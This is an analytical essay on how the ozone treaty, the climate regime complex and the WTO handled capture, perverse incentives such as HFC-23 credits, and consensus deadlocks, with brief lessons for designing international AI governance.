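American farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The treaty required developed countries to stop using it in 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. A government could nominate a use if it found that losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt the market and that growers had no feasible alternative. Growers therefore had to persuade only the US government first, and it then put their case to the other parties.

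The American request was so large that governments failed to settle it at their 2003 meeting and called an extra one for March 2004. There they allowed the United States to use 35% of its 1991 level in 2005. New production and imports could supply up to 30% of the 1991 level, the same limit as in the two years before the ban was due to start, so the ban initially changed little for those growers.

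This looks like capture, or something close to it. A small industry used a powerful government to keep a product that the treaty was meant to remove, while everyone bore the damage to the ozone layer. But the exemption did not become permanent. Governments had to nominate uses repeatedly, an expert committee examined each nomination, and the parties approved smaller and smaller amounts. The last American exemption under this rule covered 2016. The exemptions worked like sunset clauses, lapsing unless someone defended them, and this reduced the privilege over about a decade. A separate exemption for fumigating goods in quarantine continues with no end date.

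DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, gained influence less obviously. It disputed the science and fought regulation in the 1970s, then publicly supported international limits in 1986. In early March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a major scientific review, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont could afford to lose the CFC market because it expected to sell the replacements.

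DuPont had a similar interest when HFCs came under scrutiny. Mack McFarland, who wrote the 2009 warning with four others, worked for DuPont, and the projections used the company's analysis of how HFCs had replaced HCFCs. In 2008 McFarland had presented the climate benefits of a global HFC limit to a meeting of the treaty's parties. By then DuPont was developing a new refrigerant with Honeywell, another American company. I don't think this was capture as defined earlier, because stricter limits on HFCs served both the public and the company, and later measurements supported the concern about growth. The company's knowledge also helped governments find a real problem.

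The risk is that producers help governments see the problems for which they already have a product to sell. Some of the newer substitutes break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which stays in water for a very long time. Its concentrations are rising worldwide, according to the treaty's environmental panel in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation, and climate* (2024). Scientists still disagree about how harmful it is. If it proves seriously harmful, governments will have to replace these chemicals, which were themselves introduced to replace earlier substitutes.

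### How much of this AI shares

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and AI development is similarly concentrated at the top. The resemblance is weaker for substitutes, because DuPont could give up one refrigerant and sell another, while an AI developer that must hold back a model may have nothing comparable to sell.

Trade rules also helped. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A country that rejects an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment covers. These rules gave countries a reason to join and reduced leakage, though Brack records that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Trade threats can't fully explain why countries ratify, since the Kigali Amendment's bans on HFC trade with non-members begin only in 2033 and most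 countries have already ratified it.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to deny countries that stay out the advanced chips that developers need. Few companies can make those chips, so the threat could be serious for most countries, but much less so for a leading AI power with its own supply. Chip controls also do little to stop people from using a finished model once someone has copied it into their country.

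Violations of an AI treaty would also be harder to detect. CFC-11 mixes into the air, so scientists in Hawaii or South Korea can find evidence of a factory in China without asking permission. Outsiders can see a large data centre and perhaps estimate its power use, but they cannot tell what its owners are training. An AI treaty would therefore depend on inspectors or on reports from companies and governments, and the CFC-11 case gives little reason to rely on reports alone.

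Even an adjustment normally takes at least a year, with six months' notice before the vote and six months' delay after it, while AI companies replace their best models several times a year. Negotiators could shorten those periods and still let a qualified majority update the technical limits for everyone. But governments would have to agree in advance to obey decisions they might vote against. They accepted this for nearly 100 chemicals whose uses they understood fairly well. They have much more reason to refuse it for a technology that many of them expect to determine their economic and military strength.

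## Climate: from one treaty to a regime complex

Governments approached climate change much as they had the ozone layer, starting with a general convention and then adding a protocol with binding limits. In 1992 they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which almost every country joined. Its goal is to avoid "dangerous" climate change, though governments have never agreed on what that means. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for 2008 to 2012 for 39 parties, mostly rich countries and former communist states, but set none for developing countries.

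Kyoto could take effect only after it was ratified by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, its supporters could not reach 55% without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004. A rule meant to ensure wide participation had allowed one government to block the treaty.

The treaty was also hard to adjust. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the group of countries with targets so it could take part in carbon trading, but the treaty's procedures kept it out. Keohane and Victor use this case to show how a treaty's own rules can block a voluntary step towards its goal.

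In 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to Kyoto but could not agree on one. Their compromise let some countries stay within Kyoto's legal framework while others, notably the United States, took a different approach. The 2015 Paris Agreement extended that freedom to every country. Each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. It is legally required to submit the pledge but not to achieve it. Diplomats had discussed a similar idea, "pledge and review", early in the climate talks but dropped it because no government worked out how it would operate, and because European governments and campaign groups preferred simple targets with deadlines.

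Meanwhile, other institutions had grown up around the UN talks. The World Bank ran climate funds, the G20 group of large economies agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and California and several northeastern US states set their own emissions limits. Some of this was forum shopping. After critics attacked the United States for abandoning Kyoto, the Bush administration set up the Asia Pacific Partnership with five other countries, only one of which, Japan, then had a binding Kyoto target. The partnership promised cooperation on clean technology but achieved little, partly because some officials in the administration opposed any effort to limit warming.

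### Why one regime did not form

Keohane and Victor's paper came out in January 2010, weeks after Copenhagen. Part of their explanation is that climate change is several different problems. To limit emissions, governments have to stop each other from free riding. Helping poor countries adapt takes money. Research on clean energy produces knowledge that anyone can use, which tempts each government to leave the spending to others. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight raises the opposite problem, since one country might do it alone and the others might need to stop it. An institution designed for one of these tasks would suit the rest badly.

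Governments also want different things. A small group that benefits from its own arrangement has little reason to trade it for a general bargain that requires concessions. But the governments that invest most in climate policy want links to other countries' rules, because they have to compensate or pressure their economic competitors to act too. These opposing interests produce loosely connected institutions.

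Timing also matters. The European Union acted early and built its own laws around binding targets and carbon trading. By the time other large economies were ready to act, many wanted a different approach, and setting up new institutions beside the old ones was easier than renegotiating Kyoto.

### The case for a regime complex, and its limits

Keohane and Victor concede that a comprehensive regime would probably be better if it were legitimate, effective and able to adapt. But they argue that governments could not agree to one, so a regime complex should be compared with the realistic alternative, something like Kyoto, which had modest effects on most countries and created expectations that got in the way of reform. They call such a regime an institutional monopoly. Once it exists, its supporters treat every rival effort as a distraction. In 2009, for example, the main group of developing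 countries condemned attempts to work in small groups outside the UN talks, even though the talks were making little progress.

They argue that a regime complex has two advantages over the comprehensive regimes that governments might actually accept. It is more flexible across issues, because different groups of countries can accept different rules. It can also adapt more easily over time, because one part can change without waiting for the rest, and governments can try several approaches and keep those that work.

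Border taxes illustrate the flexibility. A country that limits its own emissions may want to charge for the carbon in imported steel or cement, so that its factories don't lose business to countries with weaker rules. Keohane and Victor predicted that developing countries would veto any such charge in a comprehensive regime. The EU has since introduced one on its own authority, and developing countries were still objecting to it in November 2026. The charge may reduce the shift of emissions abroad, but large markets benefit most from this flexibility, since only they can impose their rules on exporters elsewhere.

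Overlapping institutions don't guarantee these benefits. They can contradict one another, create more places where someone can block a decision, or compete by weakening their rules. Keohane and Victor therefore proposed six criteria for judging a regime complex and applied them to the arrangements of 1997 to 2008, which Kyoto dominated.

| Criterion | What it requires | The problem under Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
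| Coherence | The parts are compatible and support one another | Some countries had binding targets while their economic competitors had none |
| Accountability | States, organisations and the public can judge those responsible and penalise failure | Many states had no binding rules to answer for |
| Effectiveness | The rules are suitable and most members follow them | The treaty had no credible way to enforce targets |
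| Determinacy | The rules are clear enough for people to plan long-term investments | Members did not have to submit disputes to a tribunal |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock could destroy or transform the arrangement | The United States was dissatisfied, and other rich countries might follow |
| Epistemic quality | The rules fit the science, managers answer for them, and both can change | The rules were hard to change and the process was highly political |

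Kyoto's arrangements did not score well on any of the six criteria. That counts against one dominant treaty, but it doesn't support regime complexes either, because Keohane and Victor were scoring a complex with Kyoto at its centre. In the version published in 2011, they added that there was "little reason for optimism" about cutting emissions fast enough.

The criteria can also conflict. Epistemic quality includes the ability to revise rules, which is close to correction capacity. Sustainability means that only a large shock could change the arrangement much, which is close to lock-in if the arrangement is bad. A company planning a power station wants rules that stay the same for decades, but later governments may want to change them.

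### Paying factories to destroy their waste

The Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market set up under Kyoto, is Keohane and Victor's main example of a monopoly that proved hard to fix. It allowed governments and companies in rich countries to meet part of their obligations by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. Each credit stood for a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas. To award credits, a central board compared a project's emissions with a *baseline*, an estimate of what the project would have emitted without the payments. Sellers wanted high baselines because these earned them more credits. Buyers had little reason to object because more credits meant lower prices, so the job of protecting the climate fell to the board.

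HFC-23 was the most lucrative gas in the system. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 produce it as waste. The rules treated one tonne as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning a tonne earned 11,700 credits. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* cites a planned incinerator in the Chinese city of Quzhou that would cost $5 million to build and earn about $500 million.

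An often-quoted estimate is that payments for all the projects came to €4.7 billion, while their costs were about €100 million. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) later gave higher costs of about $13.6 million to equip a factory and $35,000 a year to run the equipment. Equipment for the 19 projects that received credits would have cost about $260 million, still a small fraction of the payments.

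With profits like these, a factory might make extra refrigerant, or make it less cleanly, to produce more waste that could earn credits. The board's experts recognised this danger early. The board limited credits to output up to each factory's highest annual level between 2000 and 2004 and excluded new factories. It also capped the waste that could earn credits at 3% of refrigerant output, or at the factory's lowest past rate if that was below 3%.

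These limits removed the incentive to produce more waste than the cap but gave factories no reason to produce less. One large American plant had reduced its waste rate to 1.37%. Experts later found that the rate in the mechanism's factories settled near 3% and rarely fell below the level that earned the most credits (CDM Executive Board, *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*). Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits than in periods when they could.

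The industry had also helped write the rule. The CDM Executive Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* traces it to a 2003 proposal for a project in Ulsan, South Korea. Three companies involved in the project supplied the proposal's documents, and with them the first version of the rule that determined how much they would earn. Regulators often need such help, because companies know their own factories best.

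### Why the board was slow and the European Union could act

The researcher Michael Wara was criticising the payments by early 2007. In 2010 CDM Watch, a campaign group, asked the board to revise the rule, and the board suspended it for new projects while its experts investigated. In November the experts reported that the rule might overstate baselines and recommended changing it. They said they could not tell which factories had been overpaid, and that some of the behaviour campaigners described was real but not universal. The board went on issuing credits to existing projects. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* quotes the board's chairman, Clifford Mahlung, as saying that it "couldn't conclude that any of the projects actually did overproduce".

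By then the 19 projects had received 52% of all the credits the mechanism had issued, which meant many people stood to lose from a correction. China had 11 of the factories, and its government took 65% of their credit revenue in tax. The World Bank had invested in HFC-23 credits and publicly defended the rule, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2010). A levy on the mechanism's credits also helped pay for climate adaptation in poor countries.

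The experts proposed cutting the creditable waste rate from 3% to 1%. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011) reported that the Chinese delegate was the most vocal opponent when the board debated this in June 2011, and that the board put off a decision. The board later sent the proposal back to the experts with two options, then adopted the 1% rate in November. But factories kept the old terms until the end of their current crediting periods, which lasted seven or ten years. At the same meeting the board renewed the Ulsan project with effect from January 2010, which entitled the project to up to 4.3 million credits under the old rule, according to EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*.

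The EU could not change the board's rule, but it ran its own carbon market and could decide which credits to accept there. The European Commission proposed a ban on HFC-23 credits in November 2010 and adopted it in June 2011. The ban applied from January 2013, with a few months' grace for companies settling their 2012 obligations. New Zealand introduced its own ban at about the same time.

The European Commission pointed out in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) that a government could recognise the mechanism without accepting every credit it produced. It objected that European governments were paying developing countries to phase out HCFC-22 under the ozone treaty while the credits rewarded factories for making it. The Commission also had a commercial motive, which, as with DuPont and HFCs, happened to coincide with the public interest. The ban also covered credits for destroying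 nitrous oxide at plants that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, because the payments were drawing production away from European factories.

The EU was not much faster than the board. It took about seven months to adopt its ban, while the board took a year after its experts' report to revise the rule, and the ban took effect later than the revision. More importantly, the EU stopped accepting credits from factories whose old terms the board had left unchanged, and it didn't need China's agreement to do so. A small buyer would have had much less effect, so this kind of correction depends on a large outsider. For AI, a comparable check might be a large market that refuses to recognise safety certificates from a lax international body.

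An outsider can refuse to follow a bad rule, but somebody still has to write a better one. The EU's decision removed the main payment for destroying HFC-23 without replacing it. Munnings and colleagues calculated that if the factories left the mechanism and stopped destroying the gas, they could release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Mahlung had made a similar objection to the ban, and HFC-23 emissions did later rise.

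Whether the credits increased total emissions is also less certain than campaigners claimed. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that some cuts had earned too many credits while others had earned none. The baselines stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so factories destroyed some extra gas without payment. The two errors roughly cancelled out, though this estimate depends on assumptions about how fast production would have grown without the mechanism. Even if every credited tonne was a real cut, buyers paid far more than the cuts cost, and the profits went to factory owners, investors and the Chinese government.

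### The consensus rule in the UN talks

The Paris Agreement has a looser design than its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, but the yearly UN climate conferences still decide by consensus, largely by default. The parties to the 1992 convention had to agree unanimously on voting rules, and oil-exporting countries, which had the most to lose from cuts in fossil fuel use, refused. The conferences have used draft rules of procedure ever since. Governments would need consensus to change how they decide, so the rule is almost completely locked in.

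In practice, the chair has some freedom to decide what consensus means. At the 2010 conference in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared the main agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection. But a chair can hardly overrule a large emitter whose cooperation the agreement depends on.

Governments that want stronger climate action have used the same veto that oil exporters use to prevent it. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the main political agreement at the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often supports developing countries' positions, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened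 to walk out. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance.

The Antalya agenda also included an item on how the UN climate talks make decisions. Governments failed to agree on that too, so the item moves automatically to the next conference.

Some countries went ahead without waiting for consensus. About 80 signed up to a goal for electricity to supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035, and growing coalitions supported plans for moving away from fossil fuels. This is the flexibility Keohane and Victor expected, although a country can easily sign a voluntary declaration and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

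Fossil fuel companies can also try to influence the talks directly. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 2,456 people with ties to the industry at the 2023 conference in Dubai, 1,773 in Baku in 2024 and about 1,600 in Belém in 2025. These counts show that the industry has a great deal of access, including through passes that some governments give its representatives, but not which decisions the lobbyists changed. The oil exporters' refusal to adopt voting rules is stronger evidence of influence. That influence worked through governments that were already part of the talks, so restricting lobbyists' passes would not prevent it.

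### What has happened to emissions

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after 2016. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. UNEP now expects about 2.8°C under current policies.

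The regime complex should not get credit for the whole improvement. The earlier period included China's fastest industrial growth, and the later one included the pandemic. Solar and wind power also spread faster than optimistic forecasters had expected, helped by national subsidies and Chinese factories that no treaty required. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but nobody can observe how those policies would have developed without the Paris Agreement. The record fits Ostrom's argument that countries and cities can make useful progress before a global authority exists to compel them.

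That progress is still far too small. On the most ambitious path UNEP considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would require emissions to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. Countries' latest pledges, if all were kept, would cut them by only 11 to 15%. The difference is 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of current emissions, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

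UNEP has published this comparison for years, so a lack of information does not explain the failure. The Paris Agreement also lets any government strengthen its pledge without asking the others. In the terms used for the ozone treaty, scientists have noticed the mistake and governments have an easy way to correct it, but most have been unwilling to bear the cost. A central agency would have faced the same reluctance when governments decided either whether to join or whether to obey.

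### After the United States left

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 the administration announced that the country would also leave the 1992 convention.

The Paris Agreement held up better under this than Kyoto did after the American refusal in 2001. No other country's pledge depended legally on the American one, and about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges by the time of UNEP's 2026 report. All the other top 20 economies cut their emissions or slowed their emissions growth in 2025, according to *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026). Parts of the regime complex inside the United States also continued, such as California's carbon market, which the state extended to 2045.

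But the loose design also made leaving easy and gave the remaining members no way to penalize a country that left. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. Partly because of the American withdrawal, UNEP raised by about 0.1°C, to 2.6°C, its estimate of warming if countries keep their pledges. Its estimate under current policies stayed at 2.8°C. Part of the increase therefore came from UNEP no longer counting a pledge that the American government had stopped intending to keep, not from higher expected emissions.

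The United States also asked UNEP to remove the American data from its 2025 report after the comment period had closed. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, refused, calling the request "obviously impossible" in an interview reposted in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The next year's report included the American increase.

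## Trade: a powerful central organisation and the ways around it

The United States left the Paris Agreement but has stayed in the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it has used its veto to block new judges and so kept the organisation's appeal court closed since December 2019. The WTO has more than 160 members and far more power over them than any climate body has, so its history shows what happens when a strong central organisation adopts a bad rule or loses a vital part.

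### How the WTO got its power

In 1947 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which mainly covered tariffs on goods. Over the following decades they added separate agreements on matters such as subsidies and technical standards, and each government could choose which ones to sign. Enforcement was weak because a panel's ruling that a country had broken the rules took effect only if every member, including that country, accepted it.

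The Uruguay Round of negotiations, held from 1986 to 1994, required governments to accept nearly all its agreements as one package, including new ones on services and intellectual property. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Negotiators also reversed the rule on disputes, and since the WTO opened in 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can retaliate with tariffs, sometimes on goods unrelated to the dispute.

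The WTO did not replace every other trade agreement, and governments have since signed hundreds of regional and bilateral ones. *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (Henning and Pratt, 2021) treats trade institutions as overlapping and arranged in a hierarchy around the WTO. Henning and Pratt expect governments to change their policies more when institutions are clearly ranked and divide the work between them. Their prediction is about how much policies change, and those changes can be harmful.

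### The effect on environmental treaties

Environmental treaties sometimes restrict trade, which can conflict with the WTO's rule against discriminating between similar products from different members. The rules have exceptions for health and natural resources, but a government that relies on them must show that its measure is necessary and isn't disguised protection for its own industry. In the early 1990s, the United States banned Mexican tuna because the fishing methods killed many dolphins. A GATT panel ruled against the ban because it was based on how people caught the tuna, not on the tuna itself.

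Campaigners feared that such rulings would discourage governments from writing any trade measures into environmental treaties, which they called a *chilling effect*. Eckersley (2003), in *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, compared the WTO to a large tiger and the environmental treaties to "a ragged collection of small cats". About 20 of the roughly 200 major treaties restricted trade, and no government had formally challenged any of them at the WTO. But defenders of an environmental rule had to show that it was compatible with trade law, while trade negotiators had no matching duty towards the environment. Eckersley (2004) concluded in the journal version, *The Big Chill*, that the WTO did limit environmental treaties, mostly in subtle ways.

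The WTO had a committee to deal with these conflicts. Its 1996 report covered ten topics and recommended no rule changes. The committee was also concerned about treaties that restrict trade with non-members, as the ozone treaty does. IATP's *Towards Coherent Environmental and Economic Governance* reports that worries about trade law hampered talks on genetically modified organisms and on long-lasting pollutants.

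This chilling effect is hard to measure, because a clause that negotiators never propose leaves no record. Later events suggest it has limits. The WTO's judges became more accepting of environmental measures in a 1998 case about shrimp nets that killed turtles. Governments put trade bans into the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and the EU introduced its carbon charge on imports despite objections. The effect is probably weakest when a large economy wants the measure.

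### How drug patents became part of trade law

Before the WTO, governments could largely decide for themselves whether to grant patents on medicines. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, administered the main patent treaty, which dated from 1883. India granted patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so Indian companies could sell cheap copies made by a different process. In the early 1980s developing countries tried to loosen the treaty further, and the talks at WIPO stalled. WIPO had no effective way to punish a country that ignored its rules.

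American drug, software and entertainment companies wanted stricter intellectual property rules and an organisation that could enforce them. Edmund Pratt, the head of Pfizer, chaired a committee of business leaders that advised the US government on trade talks. In 1986 about a dozen large companies, including Pfizer, Merck, IBM and DuPont, formed a group to get intellectual property into the Uruguay Round. The group won over business federations in Europe and Japan, and in 1988 the three published a detailed proposal. Much of it reappeared in the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which requires members to grant patents of at least 20 years on inventions in nearly every field, including medicines.

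Many developing countries had opposed the idea, but they accepted TRIPS because the package also promised better access for their textiles and farm products, and because staying out would have hurt them too much. An industry had moved the issue from a forum where the industry was losing to one with trade penalties, and had helped write the rules there. Although governments agreed to the bargain and poorer countries got extra years to comply, this comes close to capture, since an organisation meant to open markets ended up enforcing monopolies on medicines. The companies could not have achieved as much with a separate patent treaty, because poor countries could have refused to sign it.

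### Repairing the rule on exports

TRIPS allows *compulsory licences*, by which a government lets another company make a patented product without the owner's consent, usually in return for a payment. But Article 31(f) required production under such a licence to be mainly for the home market. This made the power of little use to countries without drug factories, because they had nobody to license and foreign factories could not legally make large amounts for them.

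During the AIDS epidemic, South Africa passed a law in 1997 to obtain cheaper medicines. About 40 drug companies sued to stop it and dropped the case in 2001 after a public outcry. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) traces the correction to this conflict, saying that political pressure on South Africa, especially from the United States, led African governments to demand that the WTO clarify what TRIPS allowed.

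In November 2001, ministers adopted the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that governments could use compulsory licences to protect public health. They also told negotiators to solve the export problem by the end of 2002. The United States blocked a draft solution that December because it wanted to limit the diseases covered, but members agreed on a waiver of the export limit in August 2003. Delegations representing the interests of patent-holding companies had insisted on detailed conditions. The importing country must notify the WTO of the drug and the quantity it needs, the exporter can make only that quantity, and the pills or packaging must look different from the original to prevent resale in rich countries.

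Members agreed in December 2005 to turn the waiver into a permanent amendment, which two-thirds of them had to accept. By late 2011, only about 39 of the required 102 had accepted it (Intellectual Property Watch, 2011). It took effect in January 2017 and was the first amendment to a WTO agreement (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). Members that have not accepted it still use the old text, so two versions of TRIPS are in force. The amended version applies in Côte d'Ivoire and the original in neighbouring Ghana (Trade β Blog, *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?*, 2023).

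The long delay did little direct harm because the waiver stayed in force in the meantime. The temporary waiver had corrected the rule less than two years after Doha, while the formal amendment took more than 15 years. Founders of an AI body could copy this approach by letting members suspend a rule quickly while they work on a permanent change.

However, the new rule has hardly helped anyone. Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) found only one successful use. In September 2008, after a four-year process, the Canadian company Apotex sent Rwanda the first shipment of a combined AIDS drug, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year (Intellectual Property Watch, 2008). Apotex criticised the lengthy procedure and said it would not try again.

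The delay had other causes besides the procedure. According to a chronology from Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, Canada's health regulator finished reviewing the drug in June 2006, before any country had asked for it. Once Rwanda had told the WTO what it needed, the remaining Canadian steps took just over two months. Poor countries also needed the system less than its designers expected, since India did not have to grant patents on drugs themselves until 2005 and its companies were already exporting cheap AIDS medicines. A government may also get a lower price just by threatening to issue a licence, and a count of licences would not include those cases.

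WTO members review the system every year, so they have a chance to find out which explanation is right. In South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), Syam and Munoz Tellez note that these reviews have not examined why governments don't use the system. Members have instead repeatedly extended the deadline for accepting the amendment, and 25 of them had still not accepted it by the end of 2025.

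The Covid pandemic tested the WTO's ability to act faster. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending patents and other intellectual property rules for vaccines, tests and treatments. Members took 20 months to agree on something much narrower. The June 2022 decision let eligible developing countries make and export patented vaccines for five years without the home-market limit. By then manufacturers were producing more doses than they could sell. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to include tests and treatments, but never agreed.

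### Moving the argument elsewhere

Developing countries tried to change the patent rules in TRIPS both inside and outside the WTO. With the help of campaign groups, they took the issue to institutions that dealt with biodiversity, plant genes, public health and human rights, where governments and officials were more sympathetic. Legal scholars call this *regime shifting*, a form of forum shopping in which states try to change the rules of one regime by making new ones in another. In these institutions, developing countries negotiated new treaties, reinterpreted old ones and wrote non-binding declarations. None of this could repeal TRIPS, but it gave them arguments and allies to bring back to the trade talks. At the World Health Organization, for instance, health ministries could question rules that trade ministries had negotiated.

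Rich countries could change forums too, and they had more to offer. The United States signed bilateral trade agreements with stricter rules than TRIPS. Some extended patents to make up for slow drug approval, and others barred generic drug makers from relying on the original company's test data for several years. *Back to Bilateralism?* describes such deals as a way to roll back what developing countries had gained from TRIPS. A small country negotiating alone with the United States has less bargaining power than a large group of countries at the WTO, and may accept stricter patents in return for access to the American market.

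TRIPS made this worse. If a member gives one country's citizens an advantage on intellectual property, it must give the same advantage to the citizens of all other members, with no general exception for later trade agreements. So when a country promises longer patents to American companies, European and Japanese companies normally get them too. Bilateral deals can therefore raise the level of protection step by step, while a government that wants to lower it has to persuade each partner separately. But some later corrections came from inside the United States, as in 2007, when Democrats in Congress made the Bush administration soften the medicine rules in several agreements, including the one with Peru.

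### How one member closed the appeal court

The WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, has seven seats, and three judges hear each case. Member countries fill vacancies by consensus, so any one of them could block the appointment of a judge, even though the founders had made it almost impossible for a country to block a ruling.

The United States opposed the reappointment of one judge on the World Trade Organization's appeals court in 2016 and began blocking all appointments in 2017. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear an appeal. Lower panels still rule on disputes, but a losing country can appeal to the empty court, and the ruling has no legal effect while the appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Indonesia did it in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did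 it in 2023 after losing cases about steel and aluminium tariffs.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd request, and the United States refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The American government says the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

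Other governments reject much of this criticism, but it points to a real weakness. If the judges misread a treaty, members can correct the error only by amending the treaty or by adopting a different interpretation with a three-quarters majority, and in practice they try to decide everything by consensus. The judges could therefore develop the law much faster than governments could revise it. American officials under presidents of both parties had complained about rulings for years without getting the changes they wanted. Blocking appointments was one of the few ways they had to put pressure on the court.

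The blockage was a poor correction, though, because it stopped all appeals from being heard instead of changing the disputed rulings. In July 2023 the United States circulated a paper on reforming the dispute system, but the paper made no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The United States also benefits from the blockage. At the November 2026 meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American tariffs of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods. Even if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

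One government could use the same tactic against a central AI agency if it could block the appointment of inspectors or judges. The founders could prevent this by letting officials stay in office until members agree on their successors. But a group of members could then keep a captured official in place by refusing to agree on a replacement.

### A substitute court for those who want one

In March 2020, 16 members (counting the EU as one) agreed to set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They didn't need American consent, because Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules already lets countries settle a case by arbitration if both sides agree. Participants promise in advance to use this procedure for appeals in disputes with each other. Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a pool of ten, hear each appeal, and their decision is binding.

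Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That total counts the EU and each of its 27 countries separately. If the EU counts as one participant, as it did among the original 16, there are now 35. They include China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, which joined in 2025 because it saw "no immediate prospect" of ending the deadlock, as International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025) reports. Pelc, in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, concludes from members' earlier trade policies that they joined mainly so they could bring challenges of their own.

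The arrangement has had few cases. Its arbitrators gave their first decision in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips. In July 2025 they decided a more important one, ruling for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped companies from defending their patents abroad. The number of appeals understates the arrangement's value, because a participant that loses to another can no longer block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, and may comply or settle.

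But the new court repairs the system only among the members that agreed to it. Countries that stayed out, including the United States, India and Indonesia, can still use the gap, so a small exporter with a complaint about American tariffs is no better off than before. The repair also depended on the central organisation, which supplied the arbitration clause, the panels and the body of law that the arbitrators apply. Governments with no common rules would have had to negotiate all of that from scratch.

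### Trying to reform a consensus system by consensus

WTO members agreed in 2022 to restore a fully working dispute system by the end of 2024. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, led informal talks that made some progress, and he produced a draft text in February 2024. Reports that his government had dismissed him emerged a week later, and his talks ended. Members missed the deadline, and Trade β Blog's timeline shows no reported movement since December 2024.

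Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 to discuss wider reform of the WTO. They did not agree on a declaration or a work plan, according to World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). They adopted some smaller decisions, including one to continue talks on fishing subsidies, but IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* attributes the failure to adopt the larger ones to a dispute over digital trade. Even the draft declaration would have left recommendations for action to the next conference, due in 2028. In October 2026 members were still debating how to organise the discussion, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

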